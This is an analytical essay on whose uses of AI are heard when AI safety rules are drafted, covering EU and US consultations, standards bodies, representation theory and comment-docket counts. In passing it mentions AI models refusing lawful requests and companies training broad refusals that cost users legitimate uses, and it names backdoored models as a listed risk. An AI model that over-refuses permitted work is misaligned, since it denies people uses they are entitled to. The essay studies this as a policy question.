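# Whose Uses of AI Are Represented When AI Safety Rules Are Drafted

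## How AI safety rules are drafted and where outsiders can speak

AI safety rules are the laws, technical standards, codes and official guidance that governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some ban a product, while others set out what developers should test, document or report. Officials write many of these rules, but companies, researchers and ordinary users know things about AI that officials do not, and the people who will live under a rule have some claim to be heard before it takes effect. Governments therefore hold public consultations, publish drafts for comment and appoint advisers.

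Few people who use AI ever respond to those drafting rules for it, so drafters may never hear of a use case, meaning a specific thing that specific people do with an AI system, unless someone describes it to them. Large AI companies employ staff to write to governments, but a hobbyist who publishes image models or a blind person who relies on an app that describes photographs usually has other work to do. A deployment community is a group of people who build, offer or rely on AI for a shared kind of use. It is fairly easy to show that such a community took no part in drafting a rule, but much harder to show that its absence changed the rule. Showing either depends on knowing how drafting works.

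The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a short list of practices, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, its term for models that can do many kinds of task. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the GPAI rules. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office has more than 125 staff and powers to evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions.

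The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Two agencies in its Department of Commerce have done much of the public consultation on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the President on telecommunications and information policy and writes reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements, tests and technical guidance. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates the security of AI systems.

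### The agenda and the call for input

Rulemaking begins when officials decide that a problem needs a rule. In the United States, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the prompt may be an act of Congress, an accident, a lawsuit, a presidential directive, or a petition from an interest group or any member of the public. In Europe, public scandal can also prompt a rule. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) traces a new ban in the AI Act to the outcry over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and to a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament.

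Next, officials often ask for information before they have a draft. A US agency does this by publishing a request for comment or a request for information, which invites people to answer questions. The answers go into a docket, the public file in which the agency collects comments on one question or draft. *How is a Docket organized?*, from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, explains that a docket's number gives the agency, the year and the order of opening, so NTIA-2023-0005 is the fifth docket that NTIA opened in 2023.

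That docket holds the replies to NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which ran from April to June of that year. NTIA wanted views on audits, assessments and other ways of proving that an AI system is trustworthy. It promised a report, but the request would not lead directly to regulation. Anyone could reply, but NTIA described the people it hoped to hear from as stakeholders in the "policy, legal, business, academic, technical, and advocacy arenas", which does not obviously include people who simply use AI. A later NTIA request, open until 27 March 2024, concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The President had ordered that inquiry, and the replies informed a report to him.

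The questions limit what a respondent can usefully contribute. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked about AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, and sought responses particularly from developers, deployers and computer security researchers. It excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously, general questions of generative AI security, and the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, except where these bore directly on the security of agent systems. The questions therefore did not cover complaints about chatbots refusing lawful requests.

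That request from NIST gave respondents two months to answer 24 lettered questions, nine of which it marked as priorities for people with "limited bandwidth". NIST offered the notice in Braille or large print on request. It refused comments by post, fax or email, though it gave a contact for people who could not use the website, and it warned that it would post every relevant comment without redaction. These terms are not much of an obstacle for a software company, but someone whose livelihood carries a stigma takes a real risk by signing a permanent public record.

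After a comment period closes, agency staff read the responses and may publish a summary. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) did this for the agent inquiry in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reporting wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. A summary organised around common themes is useful to officials, but it can easily leave out a use case that only one respondent raised.

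The EU's equivalent is the consultation, often an online questionnaire in which respondents choose a stakeholder category, such as company or citizen. The European Commission (2023) tells its staff to pair a public consultation, by default, with a "call for evidence" and to keep both open for 12 weeks. The call for evidence is a short outline of the planned initiative in every EU language. If it is published first on its own, it normally stays open for four weeks. The Commission must then publish a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation. According to an opinion piece in Euronews (2026), this is not enough, and the Commission should also answer the most common arguments clearly and publish summaries of stakeholder meetings and of targeted consultations, which it addresses to selected groups.

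### Drafts, comments and final text

US law sets its strictest drafting requirements for binding rules. An agency must publish the proposed rule and take comments, generally for 30 to 60 days. It must base its decision on the record, meaning the comments, data and expert opinion it has gathered, rather than on the number of comments for and against. It must also respond to the major criticisms when it issues the final rule. In principle, one well-documented letter from a tiny community can outweigh ten thousand form letters. Communities that send nothing are at a disadvantage, because their experience enters the record only if the agency's staff or another commenter includes it.

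Very little of the federal AI safety work described here obliges agencies to answer critics. That duty comes with a final rule, and a request for comment that leads to a report never produces one. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, points out that guidance documents are also exempt from the notice-and-comment procedure. NIST invites criticism of its drafts anyway. It developed its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a general guide to managing AI risks, through a request for information, several public drafts and a series of workshops. It released the framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. In August it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and took comments until 6 October.

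In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and then the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend it until they agree. The Commission usually opens its proposals for four weeks of feedback, according to the European Commission's *Comment on EU policy and law*. Once amendments begin, there is no comparable public file of views, and outsiders write to the politicians directly. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group that studies automated decision-making, sent them a paper while Parliament and Council were discussing the ban on intimate deepfakes. It supported the ban and asked for a mandatory consent request wherever a system depicts a real person. An organisation needs policy staff to know when to write. The final bargaining between the three institutions, called the "trilogue", leaves no public record, and negotiators added codes of practice for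 general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to the AI Act at that stage.

### Advisers, codes and standards committees

Much drafting remains after a law passes. The AI Act's articles are general, so the AI Office prepares guidelines to tell companies what counts as adequate testing or documentation. It hears from advisory bodies, which are standing groups of appointed outsiders who advise the officials applying or drafting rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, an Advisory Forum has a balanced membership from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. Members serve two-year terms, meet at least twice a year and can issue opinions and recommendations. A separate Scientific Panel supplies independent experts. Unlike in a consultation, only appointees can take part in an advisory body, but they can return to a subject over several meetings instead of sending a single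 letter.

The AI Office also oversees codes of practice, in which companies commit to particular ways of meeting the law. Article 56 of the Act gives outsiders unequal roles. The Office may invite GPAI providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the drafting of the code published in July 2025. After a public consultation, appointed chairs and vice-chairs wrote each draft. Members of four large working groups could answer polls in online meetings, submit written questions, fill in a questionnaire, or apply for one of ten speaking slots per meeting. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs and the AI Office.

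MediaLaws, a journal of media law, objects that working-group members did not help write the code, and that the tight schedule penalised people who could not give whole working days to it, including disabled people and single mothers. The Commission concluded in August 2025 that the code took due account of the needs of affected people. These judgements are compatible, since MediaLaws criticised the procedure and the Commission relied largely on the code's contents. They leave open whether a different procedure would have produced different contents.

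Technical standards are detailed specifications that committees of experts agree on by consensus, usually under a private standards organisation. The main committee for the AI Act is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its experts come from industry, society and academia and apply through their national standards bodies. Working groups write the text and the technical committee takes the key decisions, according to a guide for newcomers from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation. People can also take part through ANEC's own working group, which briefs the experts it sends to JTC 21. Near the end of drafting, national standards bodies publish each draft for comment, and anyone may respond.

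Drafting is, in a sense, open to outsiders. But in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, offers places on its national AI committee to "market players", and a charity or a volunteer programmer might reasonably conclude that this doesn't include them. Delays have also narrowed participation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), in October 2025 the two organisations asked for a small group of already-active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, which left no place for newcomers. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. NIST, which recognises the same tension between speed and broad participation, now uses public input to write preliminary standards called "zero drafts" before handing them to standards organisations, because AI standards need many perspectives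 that do not usually enter standardisation.

### What binds, and why the rest matters

| Text | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the AI Act | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Binding, with penalties |
| Commission guidelines on the Act | AI Office staff | Not binding; they set out how the Commission reads the law |
| Harmonised European standard | Experts in JTC 21 | Voluntary; following it creates a presumption that the product meets the law |
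| GPAI Code of Practice | Appointed chairs, with the AI Office | Voluntary; signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST staff | Voluntary |
| Reports on AI policy | NTIA staff | Advice only |

The voluntary texts carry more weight than the right-hand column suggests. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must prove to the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Small firms will rarely want to try this because it is expensive and uncertain. American guidance can also gain force in court or in an inspection. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect that one voluntary NIST profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs judging whether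 a company took enough care.

The best evidence of the voluntary standards' influence is that the EU postponed binding law partly because committees had not finished writing them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026, and lawmakers cited the delayed standards as one reason compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

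### How a listed risk becomes a rule

Most of these texts contain, or assume, a risk taxonomy, an organised list of the harms that a rule, standard or test is meant to cover. Testers build tests for the harms on the list, companies assign staff to them, and regulators ask about them. A harm that is missing may get no test and no budget, however serious it is to the people who suffer it. These lists can take shape before outsiders comment. In its 2026 request on agents, NIST had already sorted the novel risks into three kinds: attacks that feed a model hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that cause harm even though no one has tampered with them.

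The AI Omnibus amended Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers providers if they built the system for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not put reasonable safeguards in place. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, list possible safeguards, including filters, limits on use and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and its recitals allow "red-teaming", deliberate attempts to make a system produce forbidden output, to check compliance with that ban.

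The ban does not cover material that depicts no identifiable person, cartoonish bodies, or images made with the subject's explicit consent. When regulators judge how a provider should respond to users getting round its safeguards, they are to consider how it released the system, including whether the release was open source. A company can still train its model to refuse far more than the law requires, since a broad refusal is often easier to build than a precise one. People who lose a lawful use as a result have no grounds for complaint under the ban itself.

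### Three communities to compare

People who make or use lawful adult content face stigma, which can make it risky for them to sign a comment and can make other organisations reluctant to speak for them. Small open-source developers, who publish models or tools for anyone to use and modify, face little stigma. Their main problem is a lack of organisation. Many are volunteers or very small teams, spread over several countries, with nobody whose job is to read the Federal Register or apply to a standards body. Disabled people have organisations and legal rights. US law forbids discrimination against them, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, to which the EU is a party, obliges governments to consult them closely, through their representative organisations, on decisions that concern them.

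The differences between these groups help separate the possible explanations. If stigma were the main barrier, open-source developers should appear in the dockets without much trouble. If the problem were a lack of organisation, disabled people should do much better than the other two groups. If formal recognition were enough to shape a text, its influence should be easiest to find where AI rules deal with disability.

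## What it means for a use to be represented

In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote that to represent is to "make present again". Theorists still disagree about how one person makes another present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, representation always involves a representative, somebody represented, a setting, the opinions or interests put forward, and those left out. When officials draft AI rules, people often put forward a use case. Having members of a community take part does not guarantee that anyone describes its use case, and an outsider can describe it without them.

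### Presence, attention and effect

A community is present if it, or someone speaking for it, took part in the process. It gets attention if the drafters recorded or answered what it said. It has an effect if what it said changed the final text.

Suppose a small choir uses an open-weight model to make practice recordings in its singers' voices, and an agency is drafting guidance on voice cloning. The choir's director sends a letter, which the agency posts in the docket. If staff file it under "other" and never mention it again, the choir has had presence but no attention. If staff quote the letter in their summary and explain that fraudsters would exploit an exemption for choirs, the choir has received attention and a reason, but the guidance stays the same. If the guidance does exempt recordings made with the singer's consent, that counts as an effect only if the letter helped bring it about.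 If the agency had already planned the exemption, or added it because a large record label asked, the choir got what it wanted without having any effect.

Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, studied NTIA's inquiry into open-weight models and found that the agency's final report barely referred to the public's comments. NTIA cancelled a planned discussion with her about the process, so she relied on published reports and speeches. These show little attention to the comments, though staff may have read some that they never cited. She found one speech, however, in which NTIA's head described lessons from the inquiry, such as treating openness as a matter of degree.

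In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) rated consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia on a scale with separate steps for "acknowledge" and "responsive". All three governments reached "acknowledge", but none reached "responsive". Colombia's science ministry said that comments had improved its AI roadmap, yet it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content unchanged. Australia's case is less clear-cut because officials linked submissions to the creation of a temporary expert group, but Aaronson and Moreno still judged that no government had changed its policies. If officials would not have created the group without the submissions, it would count as a small effect.

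Better records would make such judgements easier. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that records people's contributions to an AI system and the influence they had. An agency could keep a similar record for a draft rule, noting which comments prompted each change.

Official records can also oversimplify what people say. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three uses of AI and surveillance technology by American local governments. In Detroit in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that police were using facial recognition against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this treated an objection to the system's existence as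 one preference to weigh against another. However, their evidence for the exchange is a radio station's report, and a council can understand an objection and still vote against it.

### People and uses

Pitkin distinguished descriptive representation, in which the representative resembles the people represented, from substantive representation, in which the representative acts in their interest. The distinction matters when researchers count who took part in a consultation. If a disabled programmer writes to NIST only about copyright, the number of disabled participants rises by one, but the drafters learn nothing about apps that describe photographs to blind people. A sighted engineer could explain those apps well without knowing what it is like to depend on one. Colombia's form asked about disability, so officials could count disabled respondents, but the count alone could not show whether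 any of them had described a use connected with disability.

A use can also enter the record in a form too vague to help anyone. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) warns that policymakers who rely on public debate or comments will find generic arguments about "AI and art" and miss the difference between artists who want to opt out of AI training and those who want to sell licences for it. The paper's evidence concerns public discourse, so its warning about comments is an extrapolation. Artists who write their own letters may well explain what they want.

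*Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) names four contexts in which it matters that a group's representatives belong to the group. The first two are mistrust between groups and "uncrystallized" interests, meaning interests that have not yet settled into known positions. In these contexts, members represent the group's interests better because they communicate better and know the group's experience. The other two are a history of political subordination and a system with little legitimacy in practice. There, having members among the representatives helps to show that the group is able to rule and strengthens its attachment to the polity. New uses of AI often involve uncrystallized interests. People who have relied on a tool for a year may never have discussed what they need from a regulator, and someone who uses it daily will notice problems that a professional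 advocate would not think to ask about. By contrast, captions on video are an old, settled demand that a competent outsider can pass on.

Someone who belongs to a group may still represent it poorly. For example, a deaf executive at an AI company may know little about deaf people who cannot afford its products. *Preferable descriptive representatives* argues that some members make better representatives than others, and recommends choosing people with strong mutual relationships with the group's dispossessed subgroups.

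### Who has a claim to a hearing

The usual argument for letting people take part is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Justinian's code of Roman law and its modern wording to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl doubted the principle almost at once, recalling a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

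*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it, so the all-affected principle has to cover everyone whom any of the options could affect. The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore concluded that, in principle, virtually everyone should vote on virtually everything. For AI rules, this would give anyone abroad who uses an American chatbot a vote on American guidance.

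Robert Nozick challenges the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it with the example of a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice deeply affects all four men, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) uses the case to separate who should decide from how they should decide. On this view, being affected by a decision rarely entitles you to help make it, but it often obliges the deciders to consider your interests. Even that has exceptions, since a hiring committee need not ask which candidate wants the job most. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, defends the principle by arguing that influence can take several forms, including a vote, a veto and a right to join the discussion. In Nozick's example, the woman has a veto, and her suitors may try to persuade her.

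Lagerspetz, a critic, reaches a similar view. He thinks a significant effect on someone's life gives them a prima facie right to a hearing, one that holds unless something outweighs it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) goes further, rejecting three common justifications for including affected people, based on protecting their interests, self-government and welfare.

These disputes matter more for elections than for consultations, because a consultation offers only a hearing. Fung and Gray also describe a passive form of influence, in which the law requires officials to review how a decision affects people who have not spoken. They suggest using the principle modestly, as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision harms people who had no influence over it, someone should investigate. The investigation may find that another principle explains the problem better.

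One dispute bears directly on lists of AI risks. Lagerspetz considers it clear that only harms can create a right to participate, while *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* rejects that view. People who lose a lawful tool suffer a harm, so they have a claim on either view, but those who would gain from a tool that a rule keeps off the market are in a weaker position if only harms count.

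### Hard cases

Representation by proxy means that an organisation from outside a community speaks for its interests. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six project-specific meetings. Pandey and Saxena compared this with an evaluation that named the outside participants, who included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family-court judge. They found no affected family recorded as a participant in any document. A parent may have attended without being recorded, and the advocacy groups may have spoken for families. But Lagerspetz holds that representation amounts to participation only when the people represented can authorise their representative, as when the disabled members of an association elect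 its leaders. A service provider may represent a use by describing its clients' needs accurately, but the clients are not participants by this standard because they cannot authorise the provider to speak for them.

**Firms that cite their users.** Suppose an image-generation company writes to the EU's AI Office that illustrators need looser filters. Its usage records may give a fuller picture of how illustrators use its product than any one illustrator could. But it has never asked them whether they would accept stricter filters in exchange for payment when it trains on their work, and on that question its interests conflict with theirs. Theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows people's stated wishes, from a trustee, who judges what is good for them. The firm is acting as a trustee, though nobody appointed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin never adequately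 explained how to identify people's objective interests and instead recommended judging representatives by their reasons for disobeying people's preferences. Officials could at least ask the firm how it knows what illustrators want. Until it has a good answer, its letter is evidence of how illustrators use the product, but weak evidence of what they want.

About a third of the individuals who answered NTIA's inquiry into open-weight models withheld their names. Aaronson could not establish why, and she objects that anonymity makes it hard to understand how people reached their views. Some gave a profession, such as artist or systems engineer. Anonymous letters are nearly useless for counting people, because one person could have sent ten of them. But they can still describe a use in detail, and officials can check the description without knowing who wrote it.

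A group may be silent in a consultation because its members don't care, never heard about it, or were afraid to sign. Mansbridge's point about mistrust implies that a group that mistrusts outsiders gains most from having its own members speak, but those members also have the most reason to stay away. An anonymous survey, or an organisation that pools members' accounts, can put the use on the record without exposing anyone. Officials then have to trust whoever ran the survey or wrote the summary, which brings back the problem of proxies.

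**Uses that harm others.** A ban on fake intimate images affects people who make them of strangers. Arrhenius limits the principle that affected people should have a say to those who are "relevantly affected". He gives the example of someone so disgusted by another person's lewd reading that it damages their well-being, and thinks they should still have no power over what the other person reads. If strong feelings do not create a claim to control other people, losing the ability to injure them presumably does not create a claim to a seat either. Drafters may still want to know how the images are made, as fraud investigators want to know how fraudsters work, without owing the makers any influence. Considering only lawful uses settles most such cases, but not those in which the draft itself would make a use unlawful. In those cases, drafters need to hear from the people who do it and the people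 it may hurt before they can tell whether the use harms others.

### What a random panel would miss

Choosing participants by lot can reduce the problem of who volunteers. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes putting questions about AI to a "representative microcosm" of the population, chosen by stratified random sampling, with experts and stakeholders available to inform its members. Such a panel should resemble the public far more closely than the people who comment on a docket do, though it can still miss small groups.

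If one person in 1,000 uses AI in a particular way, a panel of 100 people drawn independently from a large population has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905) of including nobody who does. For a panel of 40, the size of a 2023 US assembly on AI that Aaronson describes, the chance is 96%. Organisers would need 693 people for an even chance of including at least one such user, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

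The problem is worse when there are many small groups. If 100 uses each had one practitioner per 1,000 people, and nobody practised more than one, these practitioners would make up a tenth of the population. A panel of 100 people would on average include practitioners of nine or ten of the uses and miss about 90. Balancing the panel by age, region, gender and income does little to include a use spread evenly across those categories. Organisers could reserve a seat for a use only if they already knew about it.

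An open docket can serve a tiny group better than a panel chosen by lottery, because one determined member can put the group's use on the record. A panel can partly compensate by calling witnesses, but the result then depends heavily on who picks them.

### The argument that absence distorts the rules

Critics of AI rulemaking often move from the observation that some people are missing to the conclusion that the rules are distorted. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

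1. Some lawful uses of AI are absent from the drafting process.
2. Drafters learn about uses largely from participants.
3. Risk taxonomies therefore record the harms linked to the absent uses and miss their benefits and the costs of restricting them.
4. The absent people bear those costs.

Testing whether a use is absent requires a list of uses from a source other than the docket, such as a survey or usage records. Researchers can then search comments, advisers' papers and meeting notes for each one. A detailed description of a use, even from a proxy, would show that the use was not absent. Pandey and Saxena marked a claim as missing from an official document only where a community document, testimony or advocacy record showed that someone had made it. This stops researchers from inventing omissions, but it cannot detect a community that left no record.

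The claim that drafters learn from participants would be stronger if examples from comments reappeared in drafts, or if officials cited comments as their source. It would be weaker if drafts covered uses that no participant had described, because staff had found them in research, court cases or the press. Officials may also list uses before they receive any comments, as NIST did in its request on AI agents. If NTIA ignored its comments, as Aaronson complains, missing comments cannot have distorted its report. Critics who say both that officials ignore comments and that missing comments distort the rules have to show that officials learn from participants some other way, perhaps in private meetings.

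The claim that users' absence from drafting distorts a taxonomy assumes, without saying so, that drafters still hear about the harms of a use but not its benefits. Victims, police and journalists report harms, whereas the benefits are often known mainly to the people who enjoy them. If drafters heard about neither, the taxonomy would omit the use. A list of risks is not unfair merely because it leaves out benefits, since its purpose is to list harms. A taxonomy is skewed if it counts some groups' harms or benefits and omits comparable ones of other groups. For example, it would be skewed if it treated a chatbot's refusal to help medical researchers as a harm but ignored the chatbot's refusal to help novelists who write about abuse, where the loss was as serious.

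To test for skew, researchers need pairs of uses with similar harms and benefits, one with participants in the process and one without. If the taxonomy omits the harm of restriction for both uses, the lack of participants is probably not the cause. A habit of listing only the harms that AI systems cause would explain the omission better. If the taxonomy includes the harm of restriction only for the use with participants, the argument that absence causes skew becomes much stronger, although the drafters might have had other reasons to favour that use. Evidence on whether comments change rules matters a good deal here.

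Researchers can look for a rule's burdens directly, in refused requests, closed accounts and lost income. Some of these burdens may be small because users can switch to another model, and some may fall on companies that had every opportunity to comment. Others may be heavy but justified by the protection the rule gives to other people. Well-informed drafters might have imposed those burdens anyway, so showing that they fell on people who were absent from the drafting would not show that their absence was the cause.

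## Who writes to US agencies about AI

US agencies publish the comments they receive, so anyone willing to read them can check who took part in a consultation. Outsiders have done this for the two large inquiries on AI that NTIA held in 2023 and 2024. Imbue, an AI company that had submitted its own comment, covered the first in *Where are the good policy ideas?* Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, covered the second in *Talking to a Brick Wall*. Both sorted the comments by type of author, such as company or individual, so their work is better evidence of who commented than of which uses of AI were represented.

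### The accountability docket of 2023

NTIA (2023) reported receiving roughly 1,447 written comments on its AI accountability request. The government's website listed 1,476 documents, but Imbue arrived at about 1,450 after accounting for duplicates, throwaway remarks and deleted entries. Based on the information commenters submitted, Imbue counted 1,262 individuals, 76 non-profits, 52 corporations, 31 industry groups and 27 academic groups, plus a congressman and the Senate Judiciary Committee.

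On these figures, individuals wrote 87% of the comments on the docket. Another 186 came from organisations and two from Congress. Corporations and industry groups wrote 83 of the organisations' letters, which is 45% of those letters and about 6% of all comments. Non-profits wrote 41% of the organisations' letters, and academic groups wrote the rest.

Both ways of counting are correct, and people with opposite complaints about AI policy can each cite the one that supports their view. The 87% is reassuring if the worry is that ordinary people never get a chance to speak. If officials learn mostly from long, documented submissions, the 45% is probably closer to what reached them. Even the 45% may understate business influence, since an industry group sends one letter on behalf of all its members, and some members also write separately.

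NTIA's own figures are slightly different. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* reports over 1,440 unique comments, about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing on an organisation's behalf. That is around 11 fewer organisational letters than Imbue found. The gap hardly affects the individuals' share of the docket, but the share of organisations that were businesses could be as low as 41% if all 11 extra letters in Imbue's count came from businesses, or as high as 47% if none did.

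Imbue also read the letters for their content and found less variety among professional commenters than it had expected. Twenty corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation, and of those only Imbue opposed the idea. Corporations and industry groups generally wanted to regulate themselves. Non-profits and academics more often wanted enforceable legal standards, except for groups whose mission is to limit government. NIST came up in 87 of the 186 organisational letters, and commenters who mentioned its AI Risk Management Framework always did so favourably. Some had a practical reason to like it, such as the payroll company ADP, which told NTIA that it was already putting the framework into practice.

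Imbue's counts deserve more trust than its opinions about which proposals were good. The company thinks holding firms responsible for the consequences of what they build works better than requiring audits, and it judged other people's letters with that view in mind. It has published its dataset, so sceptics can check the counts by redoing the sorting.

Individuals wrote about different things. Imbue grouped most of their concerns under six themes:

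- economic disruption, including job loss and copyright infringement
- bias and discrimination
- AI that harms or manipulates people
- misinformation, deepfakes and unauthorised use of someone's likeness
- loss of privacy
- inappropriate regulation, which either leaves harms unaddressed or hampers progress

Nearly all of these themes are things people feared AI would do to them. Only the last could include someone worried about losing a tool they already use. The summary doesn't show how many individuals described such tools, because Imbue was collecting concerns and NTIA had asked how to prove that AI systems are trustworthy, not what people do with them. But an official who read only this summary would learn much about feared harms and very little about everyday benefits. The argument that absence distorts the rules depends on drafters hearing more about harms than benefits, and that imbalance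 appears here even though many individuals commented.

In its request for comments, NTIA promised to "rely on these comments", along with other public engagement, when it wrote its report. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) has a chapter on areas of significant commenter agreement right after the introduction. The chapter's overview, *Requisites for AI Accountability* (NTIA, 2024), describes the points of agreement as the views of a significant plurality, if not a majority, in the comments, but does not break them down by type of commenter.

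This seems unlikely to be true of the whole docket. A majority of 1,450 comments is 726, and the 186 organisations could supply only about a quarter of that even if they all agreed. The chapter covers topics such as independent evaluation, common testing criteria and a shortage of qualified evaluators, and it seems unlikely that 540 individuals wrote about those. NTIA presumably meant a plurality of the people who addressed each point. If so, much of the "commenter agreement" is agreement among organisations. The main worries in the individuals' letters fit best under the first heading, where NTIA notes that many commenters had serious concerns and adds that others have documented AI's potential harms well.

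### The open-weight docket of 2024

NTIA's inquiry into open-weight models gave people with a lawful use to defend a better opportunity to do so. According to its notice, the President's order required NTIA to ask about the benefits of these models as well as the risks. Fewer people replied. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362, and Aaronson found 326 after she removed duplicates. She classified the commenters by how they described themselves in their letters or on their websites.

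| | 2023 accountability docket, sorted by Imbue | 2024 open-weight docket, sorted by Aaronson |
|---|---|---|
| Comments classified | 1,450 | 326 |
| Individuals | 1,262 (87%) | 241 (74%) |
| Companies | 52 | 30 |
| Industry or trade associations | 31 | 9 |
| Non-profits | 76 | 17 |
| Academic or research bodies | 27 | 25, including think tanks |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Business as a share of all comments | 6% | 12% |
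| Business as a share of organisations | 45% | 48% |

Business's share of all comments doubled between the two dockets, but its share of the organisations that commented barely changed. The main change was an 81% fall in the number of individuals commenting, compared with a 56% fall for organisations. The narrower, more technical subject probably deterred members of the public more than people whose job is to write to agencies. The shorter comment period, about five weeks instead of two months, may also have contributed. The rows for non-profits and research bodies are less comparable, because Aaronson grouped think tanks with universities and Imbue probably counted many of them as non-profits.

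The notice was hard to answer. It had nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions, and most respondents answered one or two. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and processing data, was one of the few to answer them all. Aaronson thought the questions confused some people, and a few sent only vague remarks, tweets or artwork. A company can assign the work to its lawyers, but an artist who wants to explain how she uses an image model first has to work out which questions her use might answer.

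People also had to know that the inquiry existed. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, announced it in December 2023 in a speech to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. It was the main subject of another speech he gave at a Washington think tank on 21 March 2024, six days before comments closed. Aaronson found no evidence of wider outreach, though she points out that NTIA need not publish everything it does. The agency's report mentions two public events, which gathered views from policy and technology experts. A hobbyist who runs a model on a home computer would probably have heard of the inquiry only from another hobbyist.

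She concludes that most respondents were people with a direct stake in the outcome, such as computer scientists, engineers, artists and teachers, and that very few were consumers. Her conclusion about consumers is less certain than her counts. People rarely identify themselves as consumers when they write to a government agency, so someone who describes herself as a systems engineer is counted as an engineer even if she also uses an open-weight model at home.

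There is better evidence that the respondents differed from the wider public. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 people whether "we" should open-source powerful AI models, after giving them a short case for each side. Only 23% said yes, 47% said no and 30% did not know. Most of NTIA's respondents supported open-source systems, though many also named risks. The comparison is rough, because YouGov asked about "powerful" models and the commenters may have had all sorts in mind, but it is clear enough that nobody should read the docket as a sample of public opinion. Officials can still learn things from the comments that a poll would not show, such as what a small clinic does with an open model.

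### How much power NTIA shared

To judge the exchange between NTIA and the public, Aaronson used a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who organise consultations. The scale has five levels:

1. **Inform:** officials tell people about the issue and the decision.
2. **Consult:** officials ask for people's views.
3. **Involve:** officials work with people throughout the process, so that they understand and consider people's concerns.
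4. **Collaborate:** officials and the public develop the options together.
5. **Empower:** the public makes the final decision.

She also drew on IAP2's core values, including that organisers should seek out people whom the decision may affect and tell participants how their input affected it. She asked how the government had approached people, what material it had given them, whether a broad cross-section could have known about the inquiry, who took part, and whether the government showed that it had used the feedback. She found that NTIA had informed and consulted people but had done little at the three higher levels.

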